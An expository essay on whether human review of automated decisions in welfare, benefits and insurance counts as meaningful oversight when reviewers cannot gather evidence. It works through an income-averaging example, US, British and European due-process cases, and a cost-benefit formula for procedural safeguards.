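# Whether human reviewers of automated decisions provide meaningful oversight when they cannot find facts

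## What it means for a reviewer to find facts

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely shapes through a score, a flag or a recommendation. Public bodies and companies use automated decisions in welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a similarly broad definition, which includes software that only supplies information on which a human bases all or part of the decision. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies its stricter rules only to decisions that software makes alone.

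Laws and company policies often address concerns about automated decisions by having a person review them, either before they take effect or after somebody complains. Many reviewers, however, see only the software's output and the file behind it, and cannot take evidence, hear the person affected or test the data. The value of their review depends on what reviewing involves, and the word "review" covers at least three jobs.

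### Checking a rule, judging a prediction, establishing what is true

Some software applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as the conditions for a welfare benefit. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, lists several errors that can arise when programmers turn such rules into code: the code departs from the policy, a programmer alone decides what a vague policy means, or the software has bugs. A reviewer can catch these errors by recalculating the result from the rule and the data, but this check assumes that the data are correct.

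Other software learns from past cases which characteristics go together with some outcome, then predicts that outcome for new people. A reviewer can judge whether such a prediction is sensible by asking whether the software predicts the right thing and whether the past cases resemble the present one. The same chapter gives the example of an insurer that charges more to the owner of a bright red sports car because cars like it have more accidents, although this owner is a highly skilled driver. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer calls this kind of generalization "statistically sound but nonuniversal", because the driver meets every criterion for membership of the group but lacks the quality that the criteria predict. A reviewer who examined the insurer's statistics would find nothing wrong with them.

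Finding facts means settling what happened, or what is true of a person, by gathering and weighing evidence. *Weighing the Evidence* (Mullan and Wilton, 2016), a guide for members of British tribunals, divides the work into three steps: identifying and eliciting the relevant evidence, weighing it, and making findings based on that assessment. A reviewer who cannot add to the file can attempt the last two steps but not the first.

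The textbook chapter recounts a case that shows how much this matters. A program assessed whether people with illnesses qualified for a state-funded caregiver, and its form had a field for foot problems. An assessor visited an amputee and recorded that there were none. The entry was accurate, in a way, and the program could apply its rules to it without miscalculating. But the form had no place for what the assessor saw, and a later reviewer with only the form could not have recovered it.

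Evidence also differs in how far anyone can test it. Mullan and Wilton give significant weight to direct evidence, which comes from a person's own knowledge, because the tribunal can question the witness. Hearsay, a second-hand account, deserves less weight and some caution because nobody can question its source. They add that writing information down does not make it more reliable. These points also apply to software. Payslips, medical notes and a person's own account are primary evidence, the original material on which a fact rests. A score or summary is derived from that material, and a reviewer who has only the score cannot tell what was left out.

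A reviewer who can find facts may still get them wrong. Legal Action Group's *Nature of a fact*, part of a handbook on tribunals, defines a fact, for the purposes of a decision, as whatever the tribunal finds, which "may or may not be the 'true' fact". Witnesses misperceive and forget. Parties withhold documents, do not know that they exist, or cannot afford to get them. But unlike a reviewer confined to the existing file, a reviewer who can find facts has a way to discover that the file is mistaken.

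### An example: income averaging

In an invented case, a woman works for 13 fortnights of the year at 2,000 a fortnight, earning 26,000. In the other 13 she has no work and draws an unemployment benefit, truthfully declaring zero income with each claim. Later the benefits agency obtains her annual earnings from the tax office. Its software divides 26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year, assigns 1,000 to each, and compares the result with her declarations. For the 13 fortnights on benefit it calculates 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 of undeclared income, and the agency demands back whatever benefit she would have lost had she earned that money.

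When she complains, one reviewer has the annual total, her declarations and the formula. He repeats the division, gets the same answer and confirms the debt. Another reviewer can obtain her dated payslips, which show that she earned all 26,000 in the fortnights when she was not claiming, so she had no undeclared income and there is no debt.

It would be wrong to think that the first reviewer was careless. Call her earnings while on benefit *B* and her earnings in the rest of the year *W*. The tax office figure establishes that

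*W* + *B* = 26,000

and nothing more. The debt depends on *B* alone, and every value of *B* from 0 to 26,000 fits the total. Averaging picks 13,000, which is right if she earned at a steady rate all year. A cleverer or more senior reviewer with the same papers would face the same equation with the same two unknowns.

Using the average as a prediction assumes steady earnings. Many people do earn at a steady rate, but the assumption fits less well for people who move on and off benefits, because irregular work is often the reason they claim. Irregular pay is also common among casual workers generally. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites official statistics showing that about 53% of casual workers in Australia in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to another.

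The first reviewer could also have said that the annual total does not prove the debt. Whether he may say this depends on the burden of proof, the rule about which side must prove its case. Mullan and Wilton explain that when the evidence supports neither side, the party with the burden loses. If the agency carries the burden, a reviewer can cancel the debt from the file alone, without learning what the woman earned and when. Australia's solicitor-general took much the same view in 2019 of Robodebt, a government scheme that calculated some benefit debts from averaged tax data. He advised that such data could not "without more" show an overpayment, as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts. But if the agency's rules treat the average as correct until the claimant disproves it, the reviewer must confirm the debt on the same file.

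A reviewer who cannot add facts to a file can still be of some use by noticing that something is missing from it. To be useful in this way, the reviewer must have the authority to act on the gap and must avoid automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence or to stop looking for other evidence.

### Where reviewers sit

The earliest reviewer works inside the organization and sees the output before it takes effect. This may be a caseworker with a flagged claim or a doctor with a recommendation to refuse treatment. Nothing about the role prevents this reviewer from finding facts. The Administrative Review Council's *Evidence Facts and Findings*, an Australian guide to good practice, covers how these first decision-makers should receive evidence and determine questions of fact. But a caseworker may have no time or no permission to telephone the claimant. Review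 can then shrink to rubber-stamping, the routine approval of a machine's output without independent judgment.

After a complaint, a second employee of the same organization may look at the case. The woman in the example can now send in her payslips, if she knows they matter and the reviewer has authority to consider them.

A tribunal, or in the United States an agency adjudicator, usually has explicit power to find facts, but who must look for evidence varies between systems. Harrington and Sheffner (2021), in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, describe the range in US federal agencies. In immigration court, the two sides present their cases to a mostly passive judge. The Department of Veterans Affairs sends no lawyer to oppose a veteran who claims benefits, and its adjudicator must develop the facts of the case. The State Department decides millions of visa applications a year through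 interviews or similarly brief contacts, with few procedural protections. The veterans' model is attractive for claimants without a lawyer because someone else is responsible for requesting evidence such as payslips.

Courts are the last stage of review, and many of them deal only with errors of law. Legal Action Group's *Analysing the evidence* explains that an appeal body finds facts only if the appeal covers questions of fact or if the body gains power over the facts after identifying a legal error. Errors of law can include mistakes in handling evidence, however. On Mullan and Wilton's account, a tribunal makes a legal error if it decides on no relevant evidence or fails to explain why it preferred some of the evidence, but not merely by believing one witness over another.

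### The procedural vocabulary

Lawyers have a set of terms for what a person can expect from these bodies. Most of them appear in the formal hearing rules of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs US federal agencies. Those rules cover only a minority of cases (Harrington and Sheffner note that some experts put as much as 90 percent of federal agency adjudication outside them), but they are a convenient model.

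*Notice* means telling a person what an agency has decided or proposes, and why, early enough and in enough detail for the person to answer. Under the Act, it must include the matters of fact and law that the agency asserts. In the averaging case, the detail matters most. If the agency writes only "You failed to declare 13,000", the woman has to guess where the figure came from, but if it writes "We have assumed that you earned 1,000 in every fortnight of the year", she can see which assumption is false and which documents would disprove it.

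A *hearing* is an occasion on which she can present evidence and answer the case against her. An exchange of documents can qualify. *Cross-examination* is questioning the source of adverse evidence to test it. The Act allows only as much cross-examination as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" may require, and British tribunals have similar latitude over how much to allow. A party who dislikes a report often wants its author to attend. Mullan and Wilton advise asking whether the author's direct evidence would help to settle the facts in issue. It may not be obvious whom to question about an automated decision, but an official who can explain how the agency arrived at 1,000 a fortnight would be a good start.

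The *record* is the body of evidence and reasons that someone uses to make a decision and others use to review it. In a formal hearing, the adjudicator may not rely on anything outside the record. The adjudicator must also set out findings, which "bridge the analytical gap" between the raw evidence and the decision, a California Supreme Court phrase quoted in Borchers's *Making Findings of Fact and Preparing a Decision*. If a reviewer writes only "debt confirmed", the next reviewer cannot tell whether anyone looked at when the woman earned her money.

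Reviewers also differ in how much they must accept from the first decision-maker. In a *fresh review*, which lawyers call *de novo*, the reviewer decides the facts anew. In a *deferential review*, the reviewer accepts the first decision-maker's facts unless they lack reasonable support. Whether the reviewer can consider new evidence is a separate question. The two often go together, as in the fresh trials that Harrington and Sheffner discuss, where the parties can go beyond the agency's record. But a reviewer may be free to decide the facts anew and still have no new evidence. For example, a fresh review of the annual total and the formula reveals no more about *B* than the first review did.

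### Government agencies and private companies

How much of this a person can demand depends on who made the decision. The US Constitution's two Due Process Clauses bind government. The Fifth Amendment's clause applies to federal agencies and the Fourteenth's to state and local ones. An agency that deprives someone of life, liberty or property (which includes benefits the person is legally entitled to) must generally give them at least notice and an opportunity to be heard. What else it must provide depends on the circumstances.

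Private insurers and employers are mostly outside these clauses. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Mfrs. Mut. Ins. Co. v. Sullivan* (1999) concerned insurers that suspended payment for injured workers' treatment while an independent medical professional reviewed whether the treatment was reasonable and necessary. State law required the insurance and authorized the suspension, but the Court held that extensive regulation does not make private insurers state actors (summarized in Nuzzo, 2000, *Private Insurers Suspending Workers' Compensation Benefits Are Not State Actors*). A private body may still have to comply with due process if the government has delegated a public function to it or controls it, so a contractor that runs a benefits program for a state cannot assume that it is exempt.

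Elsewhere, a person's protections come from statute and contract. For employee benefit plans, including many workplace health plans, the main statute is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA. Section 503 requires a plan to give specific written reasons for a denial and to offer a "full and fair review". A Department of Labor regulation adds that the plan must say what further material the claimant needs to supply, and why. Plans do not always do this. In *Halo v. Yale Health Plan*, a case in the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, at least one of the plan's notices gave no explanation beyond "SERVICE NOT AUTHORIZED". Where no statute of this kind applies, a person has only the protections the contract promises, and companies are often free to decide for poor reasons.

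Review in both settings raises the question of whether a reviewer who cannot find facts provides meaningful oversight of an automated decision. Some say it does not, because a person can correct a false premise only at a hearing on the facts. Others would weigh each added procedure against its cost, and require fact-finding only where it would prevent enough serious errors to justify the expense. A third view is that a hearing is unnecessary if the reviewer has the authority to overturn the machine's decision and the competence to see when it is wrong. Still others would place the safeguards on the system itself, through testing, audit and monitoring, arguing that no reviewer of single cases can make up for a bad system.

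## The view that review requires a hearing on the facts

On this view, when a decision depends on a disputed fact about someone, a review is worth little unless the reviewer can take evidence on that fact, including from the person affected. Its supporters draw on court decisions, nearly all about human officials. The best known, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), is closely relevant to automated decisions because the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a review procedure in which a senior official worked from a file.

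### The review that New York City offered

Twenty New Yorkers on welfare sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without a hearing. Some of the disputes were about plain facts. Juan DeJesus, for example, lost his payments for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, but he maintained that he did not use drugs.

After the suits began, the city adopted a new procedure. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss the doubts with her. If the caseworker then recommended ending the aid and a supervisor agreed, the supervisor sent the recipient a letter giving the reasons. She had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could add a written statement, with a lawyer's help if she had one. If the higher official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. The recipient could have a "fair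 hearing" only after that, at which an independent state officer would take oral evidence and allow cross-examination. If she won, she would get her back payments. The rules required this hearing within ten working days of the request and a decision within another twelve, but officials did not keep to those limits.

This procedure was more generous than many reviews of automated decisions. The higher official could keep the payments going, saw the record and could read the recipient's own account. The Court still held that the procedure violated due process because the recipient could not appear before that official, give evidence orally or question adverse witnesses, omissions it called "fatal".

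### What the Court required instead

A recipient must receive notice detailing the reasons for ending the aid, early enough to respond. New York City's notice met this requirement. Its letter and a conversation with the caseworker told people the legal and factual grounds for the department's doubts, and the Court declined to say that seven days' notice was always too short. The procedure was still inadequate because DeJesus could know exactly which claim about him was false and have no chance to tell the deciding official so in person.

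The recipient must also be able to present evidence and arguments orally. The Court reasoned that most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. It added that someone writing a statement cannot see which points the decision-maker finds important, and so cannot adjust to them, and that writing is a poor basis for judging whether a person is telling the truth. The caseworker could not safely speak for the recipient either, having usually gathered the facts used against them. These reasons depend on who the claimant is, and are weaker for a hospital disputing a bill or anyone with a competent lawyer.

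The next requirement is the opportunity to *confront and cross-examine adverse witnesses*, which the Court thought due process required in "almost every setting where important decisions turn on questions of fact". It quoted an earlier decision, which said that the government must disclose documents so that the person can show they are untrue, and that testing evidence is even more important when it comes from witnesses, who may misremember or lie. Part of this reasoning does not apply to software, which does neither. But people often supply the data. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, and questioning that assessor would have exposed the mistake.

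The decision-maker must be impartial. An official with some earlier involvement in the case may still decide it, but should not have taken part in the determination under review. If a supervisor approved a fraud flag, for example, someone else has to hear the complaint about it.

Finally, the *decision must rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing*. To show this, the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence behind them. An official who listened to DeJesus and then stopped his aid because of a score that nobody mentioned at the hearing would breach this requirement.

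The U.S. Supreme Court did not want these hearings to become trials. The state had to let the recipient bring a lawyer but did not have to provide one, and the official did not have to write a full opinion or make formal findings. The Court also left open whether written submissions would be enough when nobody disputes the facts. *Goldberg* therefore does not support the broader claim that every review needs a hearing. A claimant who accepts all the agency's data and argues only that the software misapplied the rule falls outside the holding.

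### The person who decides must consider the evidence

A hearing achieves little if one official listens and another decides without learning what was said. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), about the rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. A statute allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to fix the rates after a "full hearing". An examiner took extensive testimony, and the agents complained that the Secretary had then made his order without hearing or reading it. The Court answered that "the one who decides must hear." Lexplug's *Morgan v. United States*, a summary for law students, explains that the deciding officer must personally consider and appraise the evidence and cannot delegate that duty entirely to staff. The officer need not attend the hearing, since an examiner can take the testimony and subordinates can sift and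 analyse it.

When the dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court two years later, in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court voided the Secretary's order because the agents had still not had a full hearing. Staff who had argued the government's side prepared the findings, and the Secretary adopted them without letting the agents see and answer them, which is much like rubber-stamping. A reviewer who signs findings prepared by software is in the Secretary's position, and the person affected is in the agents'.

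Breaches of this rule are hard to prove. Later in the same litigation, in 1941, the Court disapproved of questioning the Secretary about how he had studied the record. The time a decision-maker spent on a case is sometimes the best evidence available, and judges disagree about what it shows. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (Pasquale, 2021) compares two immigration cases. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a member of the US Board of Immigration Appeals decided more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each. The federal appeals court accepted this as a way of managing a high caseload. In the other, from Australia, a minister spent 43 minutes on two cases with more than 700 pages of material, and a judge ruled that this was too little time for the "active intellectual process" the law required.

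### Disputes about sums and disputes about fault

Supporters of hearings need not claim that every factual dispute requires an oral hearing. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished between two kinds of dispute over Social Security overpayments, which the agency recovered by reducing a person's later benefits. A person who objected could ask for reconsideration, arguing that there had been no overpayment or that the amount was wrong. She could also ask for a waiver, which the statute required if she was "without fault" and recovery would either defeat the purpose of the program or be "against equity and good conscience". A regional office decided both kinds of request from written documents. She could not present her case in person to someone with authority to decide it until the deductions had begun.

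The Court allowed the agency to keep deciding requests for reconsideration on paper. Most of these requests involved fairly simple calculations, often from earnings reports that the recipients had filed themselves, and the occasional case in which honesty mattered did not justify a hearing for everyone. Waiver requests, however, required the agency to assess fault, which under its own regulations depended on all the circumstances, including a person's intelligence, physical and mental condition and good faith. The Court did not see how an official could judge these without personal contact, and said written submissions are a particularly poor way to distinguish "a genuine hard luck story from a fabricated tall tale". It therefore required the agency to hold an oral hearing before making any deductions if the recipient had asked for a waiver. The Court based this requirement on the statute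 and expressly avoided deciding whether the Constitution would require the same.

Under this distinction, the woman whose annual earnings the agency averaged would seem to get only a review on paper, because she disputes a sum. That could be enough if the reviewer accepts new papers, since her payslips prove her case without anybody having to judge her honesty. But the Court based its confidence in paper review on cases in which the earnings figures were mostly sound and the dispute was about arithmetic. In her case the arithmetic is sound, but the agency assumed the figure for each fortnight. An agency that sorts complaints into "calculation" and "credibility" would put hers in the first group and repeat the calculation.

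Between January 1977 and October 1978, under orders from the lower courts, the agency held about 2,000 short personal conferences with people who had asked for waivers. Thirty of them led the agency to reverse its decision. The Court took this to confirm that officials misjudge some cases without a hearing. But the reversal rate was only 1.5 percent. Paper review may have been right nearly every time, or the employees who held the conferences may have been reluctant to overrule their colleagues. Nobody independently checked the other 1,970 cases, so we cannot tell from these figures which explanation is right.

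### Whether a reviewing court can admit new evidence

The reviewers in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) were federal judges, whose competence and independence were not in doubt. Military tribunals had classified prisoners at Guantánamo Bay as enemy combatants. According to The Nation's *Supreme Court Deals Death Blow to Gitmo*, those tribunals relied primarily on secret accusations and denied the prisoners lawyers and the chance to submit evidence of their innocence. Congress had let a federal appeals court review the tribunals' decisions, but the prisoners could not present new evidence there either.

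In *Boumediene v. Bush*, the Court held that this was not an adequate substitute for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge tests whether a detention is lawful. It said a reviewer must have some ability to correct errors, to assess whether the government's evidence is sufficient and to consider relevant evidence in the prisoner's favour. Of all the American cases, this one most clearly supports the claim that a good reviewer cannot make up for a closed file. It is also the furthest from ordinary administration, because the prisoners had been detained for years without trial and the Court was applying the constitutional guarantee of habeas corpus.

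European human rights law has a comparable rule for much more ordinary disputes. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when their civil rights and obligations are at stake. Officials who are not independent make many first decisions, and the European Court of Human Rights accepts this if a body with "full jurisdiction" can review them. The Court does not always require that this body can decide the facts afresh, and two British cases illustrate the difficulty.

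In *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), a woman had claimed housing benefit late and needed to show good cause for the delay. A board of councillors from the council that was refusing to pay did not believe her explanation. The High Court could overturn an unlawful or irrational decision, but it could not rehear the evidence or form its own view of her honesty. The European Court found a violation of Article 6 because the board had decided a simple question of fact that required no specialist knowledge, and no independent body could decide it again.

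The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, had accepted a similar arrangement in *Runa Begum v Tower Hamlets* (2003). A homeless woman refused a flat the council had offered her, saying that there were drugs and racism in the area and that her estranged husband visited the building. A council employee reviewed her objections and rejected them, and she could appeal to a court only on points of law. The Lords held that this was enough. They saw the findings of fact as steps towards a broader judgment about whether the flat was suitable, which Parliament had entrusted to housing officials. Lord Hoffmann also gave weight to the cost of bringing independent fact-finders into a welfare scheme.

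One can reconcile the two rulings by asking whether the disputed fact settles the case or only contributes to a wider assessment. But whether a husband visits a building is as plain a fact as why a form arrived late. The distinction also gives agencies an incentive to describe their decisions broadly. A decision to stop a claim because the claimant lied about her address looks like *Tsfayo*, but the agency can argue that the case is closer to *Runa Begum* if it describes the decision as an overall assessment of risk in which her address was one of forty factors.

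### Applying the tradition to software

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) was an early and influential attempt to apply these requirements to software. She examined American systems that administered Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits, and found that many failed to give adequate notice. Systems in California and Texas had ended people's benefits without warning. Some people whom software had wrongly identified as owing child support never received notice of the supposed debt. When notices arrived, they often gave little explanation, and the systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so an official who wanted to explain a decision had nothing to look up.

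The law on notice was already reasonably clear. Citron cites *Cosby v. Ward* (1988), in which a federal appeals court found computer-generated notices deficient because they did not tell claimants they had violated a rule of thumb. Bad notice also keeps some people from getting a hearing, because they cannot tell what they are accused of and do not ask for one.

Citron's more troubling argument concerns people who do get a hearing, with all the safeguards of *Goldberg*. She argues that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is correct. Even an officer who is fair between two human witnesses would "likely have a bias for computer systems". The claimant then has to overcome that presumption, often without being able to reconstruct how the system should have reached its result. Courts generally disqualify an adjudicator only for a personal connection with the parties or a financial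 stake in the case, so the law offers no remedy for a tendency to trust software. Citron concludes that the guarantee of an impartial reviewer "may be illusory".

Citron infers this from research on automation bias in general, and she words it with some caution. If she is right, there is reason to strengthen hearings, for instance with an expert who can explain the program, though she expects the cost-benefit test of *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to be an obstacle. There is also reason to doubt that hearings are enough, and she proposes that quality control of the system should take over part of their work.

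Pasquale is more concerned with protecting the hearing than with adapting it. He argues that, outside trivial and routine matters, due process has four core features: people must be able to put their side, a human being must decide, that person must give reasons, and there must be a way to appeal. This list is shorter than the one in *Goldberg*. It doesn't list cross-examination separately, but it adds the requirement of a human judge, which did not need to be stated in 1970. Pasquale acknowledges that, as far as he can tell, no court of last resort has decided whether due process requires a human being to give the notice, the explanation and the hearing.

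A reviewer who sees only the file may meet Pasquale's second requirement but not the first. Pasquale thinks this failure matters even if the result is correct. He draws on the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who hold that people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way, and that this has value even if it does not improve accuracy. On this view, an agency owes claimants a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what losing a benefit is like.

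He also argues that people should not be able to sell these protections. He imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let it monitor their social media accounts and agree that a machine learning program may end their benefits without appeal. Someone in urgent need may sign without thinking through the consequences. Once many people have signed, those who refuse begin to look as if they have something to hide, so each person who signs adds to the pressure on others to do the same.

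### The argument in steps

Leaving dignity aside, the argument about accuracy can be set out as follows.

1. Many automated decisions are right only if some factual premise about the person is true.
2. Such a premise can be false even though the file is consistent with it and the software has applied its rules correctly.
3. In those cases only evidence from outside the file can show the error, and the person affected often has that evidence or knows where to find it.
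4. A reviewer who can neither receive such evidence nor test the evidence already in the file cannot discover the error.
5. Review provides meaningful oversight of a decision only if the reviewer can discover and correct the errors on which the decision depends.
6. Therefore, where a decision depends on a disputed fact that the file cannot settle, review by someone who cannot find facts is not meaningful oversight.

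The averaging example establishes the second premise, and the third and fourth follow closely from what it means for a file to be incomplete. These last two need a qualification, because where the agency carries the burden of proof, a reviewer can still cancel the decision as unproven, though without discovering the truth.

Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Someone who thinks review exists mainly to catch misapplied rules, or to keep an official accountable for the outcome, will say review can be meaningful without catching every kind of error.

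The conclusion is only that someone must be able to gather evidence, which an official could do by writing to an employer for payslips. To show that review requires an oral hearing, one must also show that the dispute depends on whether the person is believable, as with the waivers in *Yamasaki*, or that she cannot put her case in writing, as the Court assumed of welfare recipients in *Goldberg*.

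### The objection that these cases concern liberty or subsistence

*Boumediene* was about imprisonment and *Goldberg* about destitution, so a critic can reasonably ask what they prove about a refused loan or a disputed parking fine. In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court itself said the "crucial factor" was that ending welfare might deprive an eligible person of the means to live while he waited for a decision. It said this factor was absent for a dismissed government employee or a taxpayer who had lost an exemption. Two years later, a separate opinion in *Richardson v. Wright* (1972) raised the question whether the government could limit people on disability benefits to written submissions when it could not do so to people on welfare. In *Mathews*, the Court held that the government could stop disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing.

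The reply is that the stakes in *Goldberg* determined when the hearing had to take place. The city did not dispute that recipients had a right to an evidentiary hearing after their aid stopped, but the Court decided that people without other means could not wait that long. The other cases did not all involve desperate people. The parties in *Morgan* were businesses arguing about their rates, and in *Yamasaki* the average overpayment to retired people and survivors was a little over $500 in 1977. Pasquale relies especially on *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), which concerned pupils suspended from school for up to ten days. Even for these short suspensions, the Court required schools to give pupils notice of the charges and, if they denied them, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to give their side.

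The reply works, but it secures fewer procedural protections than *Goldberg* did. As Citron notes, the Court in *Goss* refused the pupils a full evidentiary hearing because of the cost of giving one in every future case. When the stakes are low, a person may have to do without a lawyer or cross-examination. She is still entitled to give her own account to someone who can act on it, and a reviewer confined to the machine's output and the file does not give her that opportunity. Due process seldom binds private lenders or insurers, so against them supporters of the view may have only the argument about accuracy.

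Dissenting in *Goldberg*, Justice Black objected that the majority had simply weighed the recipient's interest against the government's, and that "nothing" in the decision "indicates what tomorrow's balance will be". If a right to a hearing comes from weighing interests, a later court can weigh them differently and take the right away. Pasquale tries to prevent this by calling the core of due process inalienable. But he exempts trivial and routine cases, and it is hard to see how a court could identify those without considering what the person stands to lose and what a hearing would cost.

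## The view that procedure should be weighed against its cost

Others think courts and agencies should do the weighing of interests that Justice Black objected to. Every procedure uses money and staff time that could go elsewhere, so in their view a person should get a hearing, or a reviewer with the power to gather evidence, only where it would prevent enough harm to justify the expense. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), whose framework American courts have used for such questions ever since.

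### Eldridge's case

Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968, at first for chronic anxiety and back strain. He later turned out to have diabetes. In March 1972 the state agency monitoring his condition sent him a questionnaire. He answered that he was no better and named the doctors who had treated him. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively decided his disability was over. It explained that his diabetes was under control, that his back did not severely restrict him and that his emotional problems no longer ruled out all work. It offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His benefits stopped that summer.

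Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider and, if that failed, had a full evidentiary hearing before an administrative law judge. He sued instead, arguing that under *Goldberg* the hearing had to come before the payments stopped. Two lower courts agreed with him, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, with two justices dissenting.

The case supports file-only review less than it may appear to. The parties disagreed only about when the hearing had to be held. The Court repeated that some form of hearing must take place before a person finally loses property, and Eldridge accepted that the procedures would have been adequate if his payments had continued until the hearing. The officials who worked on paper could also add to the file by requesting medical reports, ordering an examination by an independent doctor when the evidence conflicted, and considering whatever Eldridge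 sent. Every review before the case reached a court was a fresh review. The Court therefore approved fact-finding on paper, which is different from review without fact-finding.

### The three factors

The U.S. Supreme Court told judges to consider the private interest that an official action affects, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help. Judges must weigh these against the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguard would require.

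A claimant who eventually won received back payments, so Eldridge's interest was in having an income during the wait, which was more than a year. The Court admitted the wait could cause significant hardship, but thought a disabled worker was likely to need the money less than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits did not depend on poverty and the worker might have savings, a working relative or other public aid. Justice Brennan, in dissent, called this speculative. While Eldridge waited, he lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children slept in one bed.

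In assessing the risk of error, the Court relied on the kind of evidence involved. A worker had to prove his disability by clinical or laboratory methods, and the Court found this question more "sharply focused and easily documented" than eligibility for welfare, which often depends on whether a witness is telling the truth. Most disability cases depended on reports by specialists who had personally examined the claimant. Doctors can generally express themselves in writing, and X-rays and test results are easier to put on paper than to describe aloud. The agency also told claimants in its questionnaire what information mattered, and in a letter which points it thought decisive, so they could adapt their answers to its concerns, which the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* could not do in writing.

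The Court conceded that honesty would matter in some disability cases, but held that procedural rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The drawback is that someone with an unusual case gets a procedure designed for typical ones. Eldridge was probably not an exception, since an X-ray would be better evidence of arthritis of the spine than his testimony.

This reasoning applies to automated decisions only if the evidence is equally good. The Court relied on written medical reports because it regarded them as "routine, standard, and unbiased" and the doctors who wrote them had seen the patient. If an agency replaced those reports with a computer's estimate of the probability that a claimant had recovered, it would need some other reason for skipping the hearing.

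The parties' cost estimates varied widely, and the Court said only that the extra expense "would not be insubstantial". It expected most claimants to ask for a hearing if their benefits continued until one was held. It also observed that, because a program's resources are limited, the cost of protecting people who are probably ineligible may come "out of the pockets of the deserving", citing *Some Kind of Hearing* by the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly (1975).

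### What the reversal rates measured

Supporters of Eldridge, including the trade union federation AFL-CIO, argued that the existing procedure must be inaccurate because claimants so often won on appeal. The two sides put the reversal rate anywhere from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent because they divided different numbers of reversals by different numbers of people.

| Rate | Reversals counted | Divided by |
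|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | Those made after an unsuccessful reconsideration | Reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed |
| 12.2% | Those made at any stage | All denials of benefits |
| 3.3% | Those made after an unsuccessful reconsideration | All denials of benefits |

At these rates, if the agency cuts off 1,000 people, 122 eventually get their benefits back, 89 at reconsideration and 33 later. If those 33 are 58.6 percent of the people who appealed beyond reconsideration, about 56 people did so. Apart from them and the 89 who won at reconsideration, about 855 people either never asked for reconsideration or lost and went no further. This estimate assumes that the figures describe comparable groups of claimants.

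The Court thought the 58.6 percent figure overstated the problem. It also saw a reason to leave out reversals at reconsideration, since the median wait for one was only two months and those claimants lost less. But 3.3 percent underestimates how often the agency was wrong, because it counts all 855 people who stopped as correctly cut off. Some of them may have been too ill or discouraged to continue. The 58.6 percent figure is probably too high, since people with strong cases have more reason to persist. Anyone who quotes an overturn rate for an insurer or a benefits agency today needs to explain which of these calculations produced it.

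The Court treated the statistics as relevant but "certainly not controlling", partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage. In fiscal 1973, 30 to 40 percent of the appealed cases included a new medical examination. A reversal might therefore reflect better evidence rather than a mistake by the first official, but that hardly counts against fact-finding. If claimants won because a doctor examined them again, evidence from outside the file corrected the decision, and a reviewer confined to the file would not have corrected it.

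### The test as an inequality

Citron cites the judge and economist Richard Posner, who describes the *Mathews* test as minimizing the sum of two costs, the cost of erroneous decisions and the cost of running the procedure. This description leads to a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability of error without a proposed safeguard, *q* the probability with it, *H* the harm that an error does, and *C* the cost of the safeguard per case. Without the safeguard, the expected cost of a case is *pH*. With it, the expected cost is *qH* + *C*. The safeguard is worth having when the second sum is smaller, which is to say when

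(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*

To take invented numbers, suppose that wrongly stopping a benefit does 5,000 of harm and that an oral hearing lowers the probability of error from 10 percent to 4 percent. The hearing then prevents 0.06 × 5,000 = 300 of expected harm, and the agency should offer it if it costs less than 300. If the harm were only 500, the hearing would prevent 30 of expected harm, which is too little to justify its cost but perhaps enough to justify a telephone call.

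The test depends on how much a review lowers the probability of error, which is a problem for many human reviewers. If a reviewer can only repeat the software's calculation, *q* equals *p* for any error in the data, and the left side of the inequality is zero. The review is then a waste of money as protection against such errors, however cheap it is. It may still be worth having for other errors, such as a misapplied rule. But someone who favours weighing costs has no reason to favour a review merely because it is the cheapest available.

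The formula also shows why the dispute over reversal rates mattered. In the group of 1,000 claimants, the 33 late reversals represent 33 × 5,000 = 165,000 of harm. If only the same 56 people ask for an early hearing, each hearing is worth a little over 2,900. If all 1,000 ask, because asking keeps the payments coming, and the hearings reveal only the same 33 errors, each is worth 165. If one in ten of the 855 who stopped also turns out to have been eligible, the value rises to about 590. The case for a hearing depends heavily on how many people would ask for one and how many of those who stopped were eligible, and the Court did not know either number.

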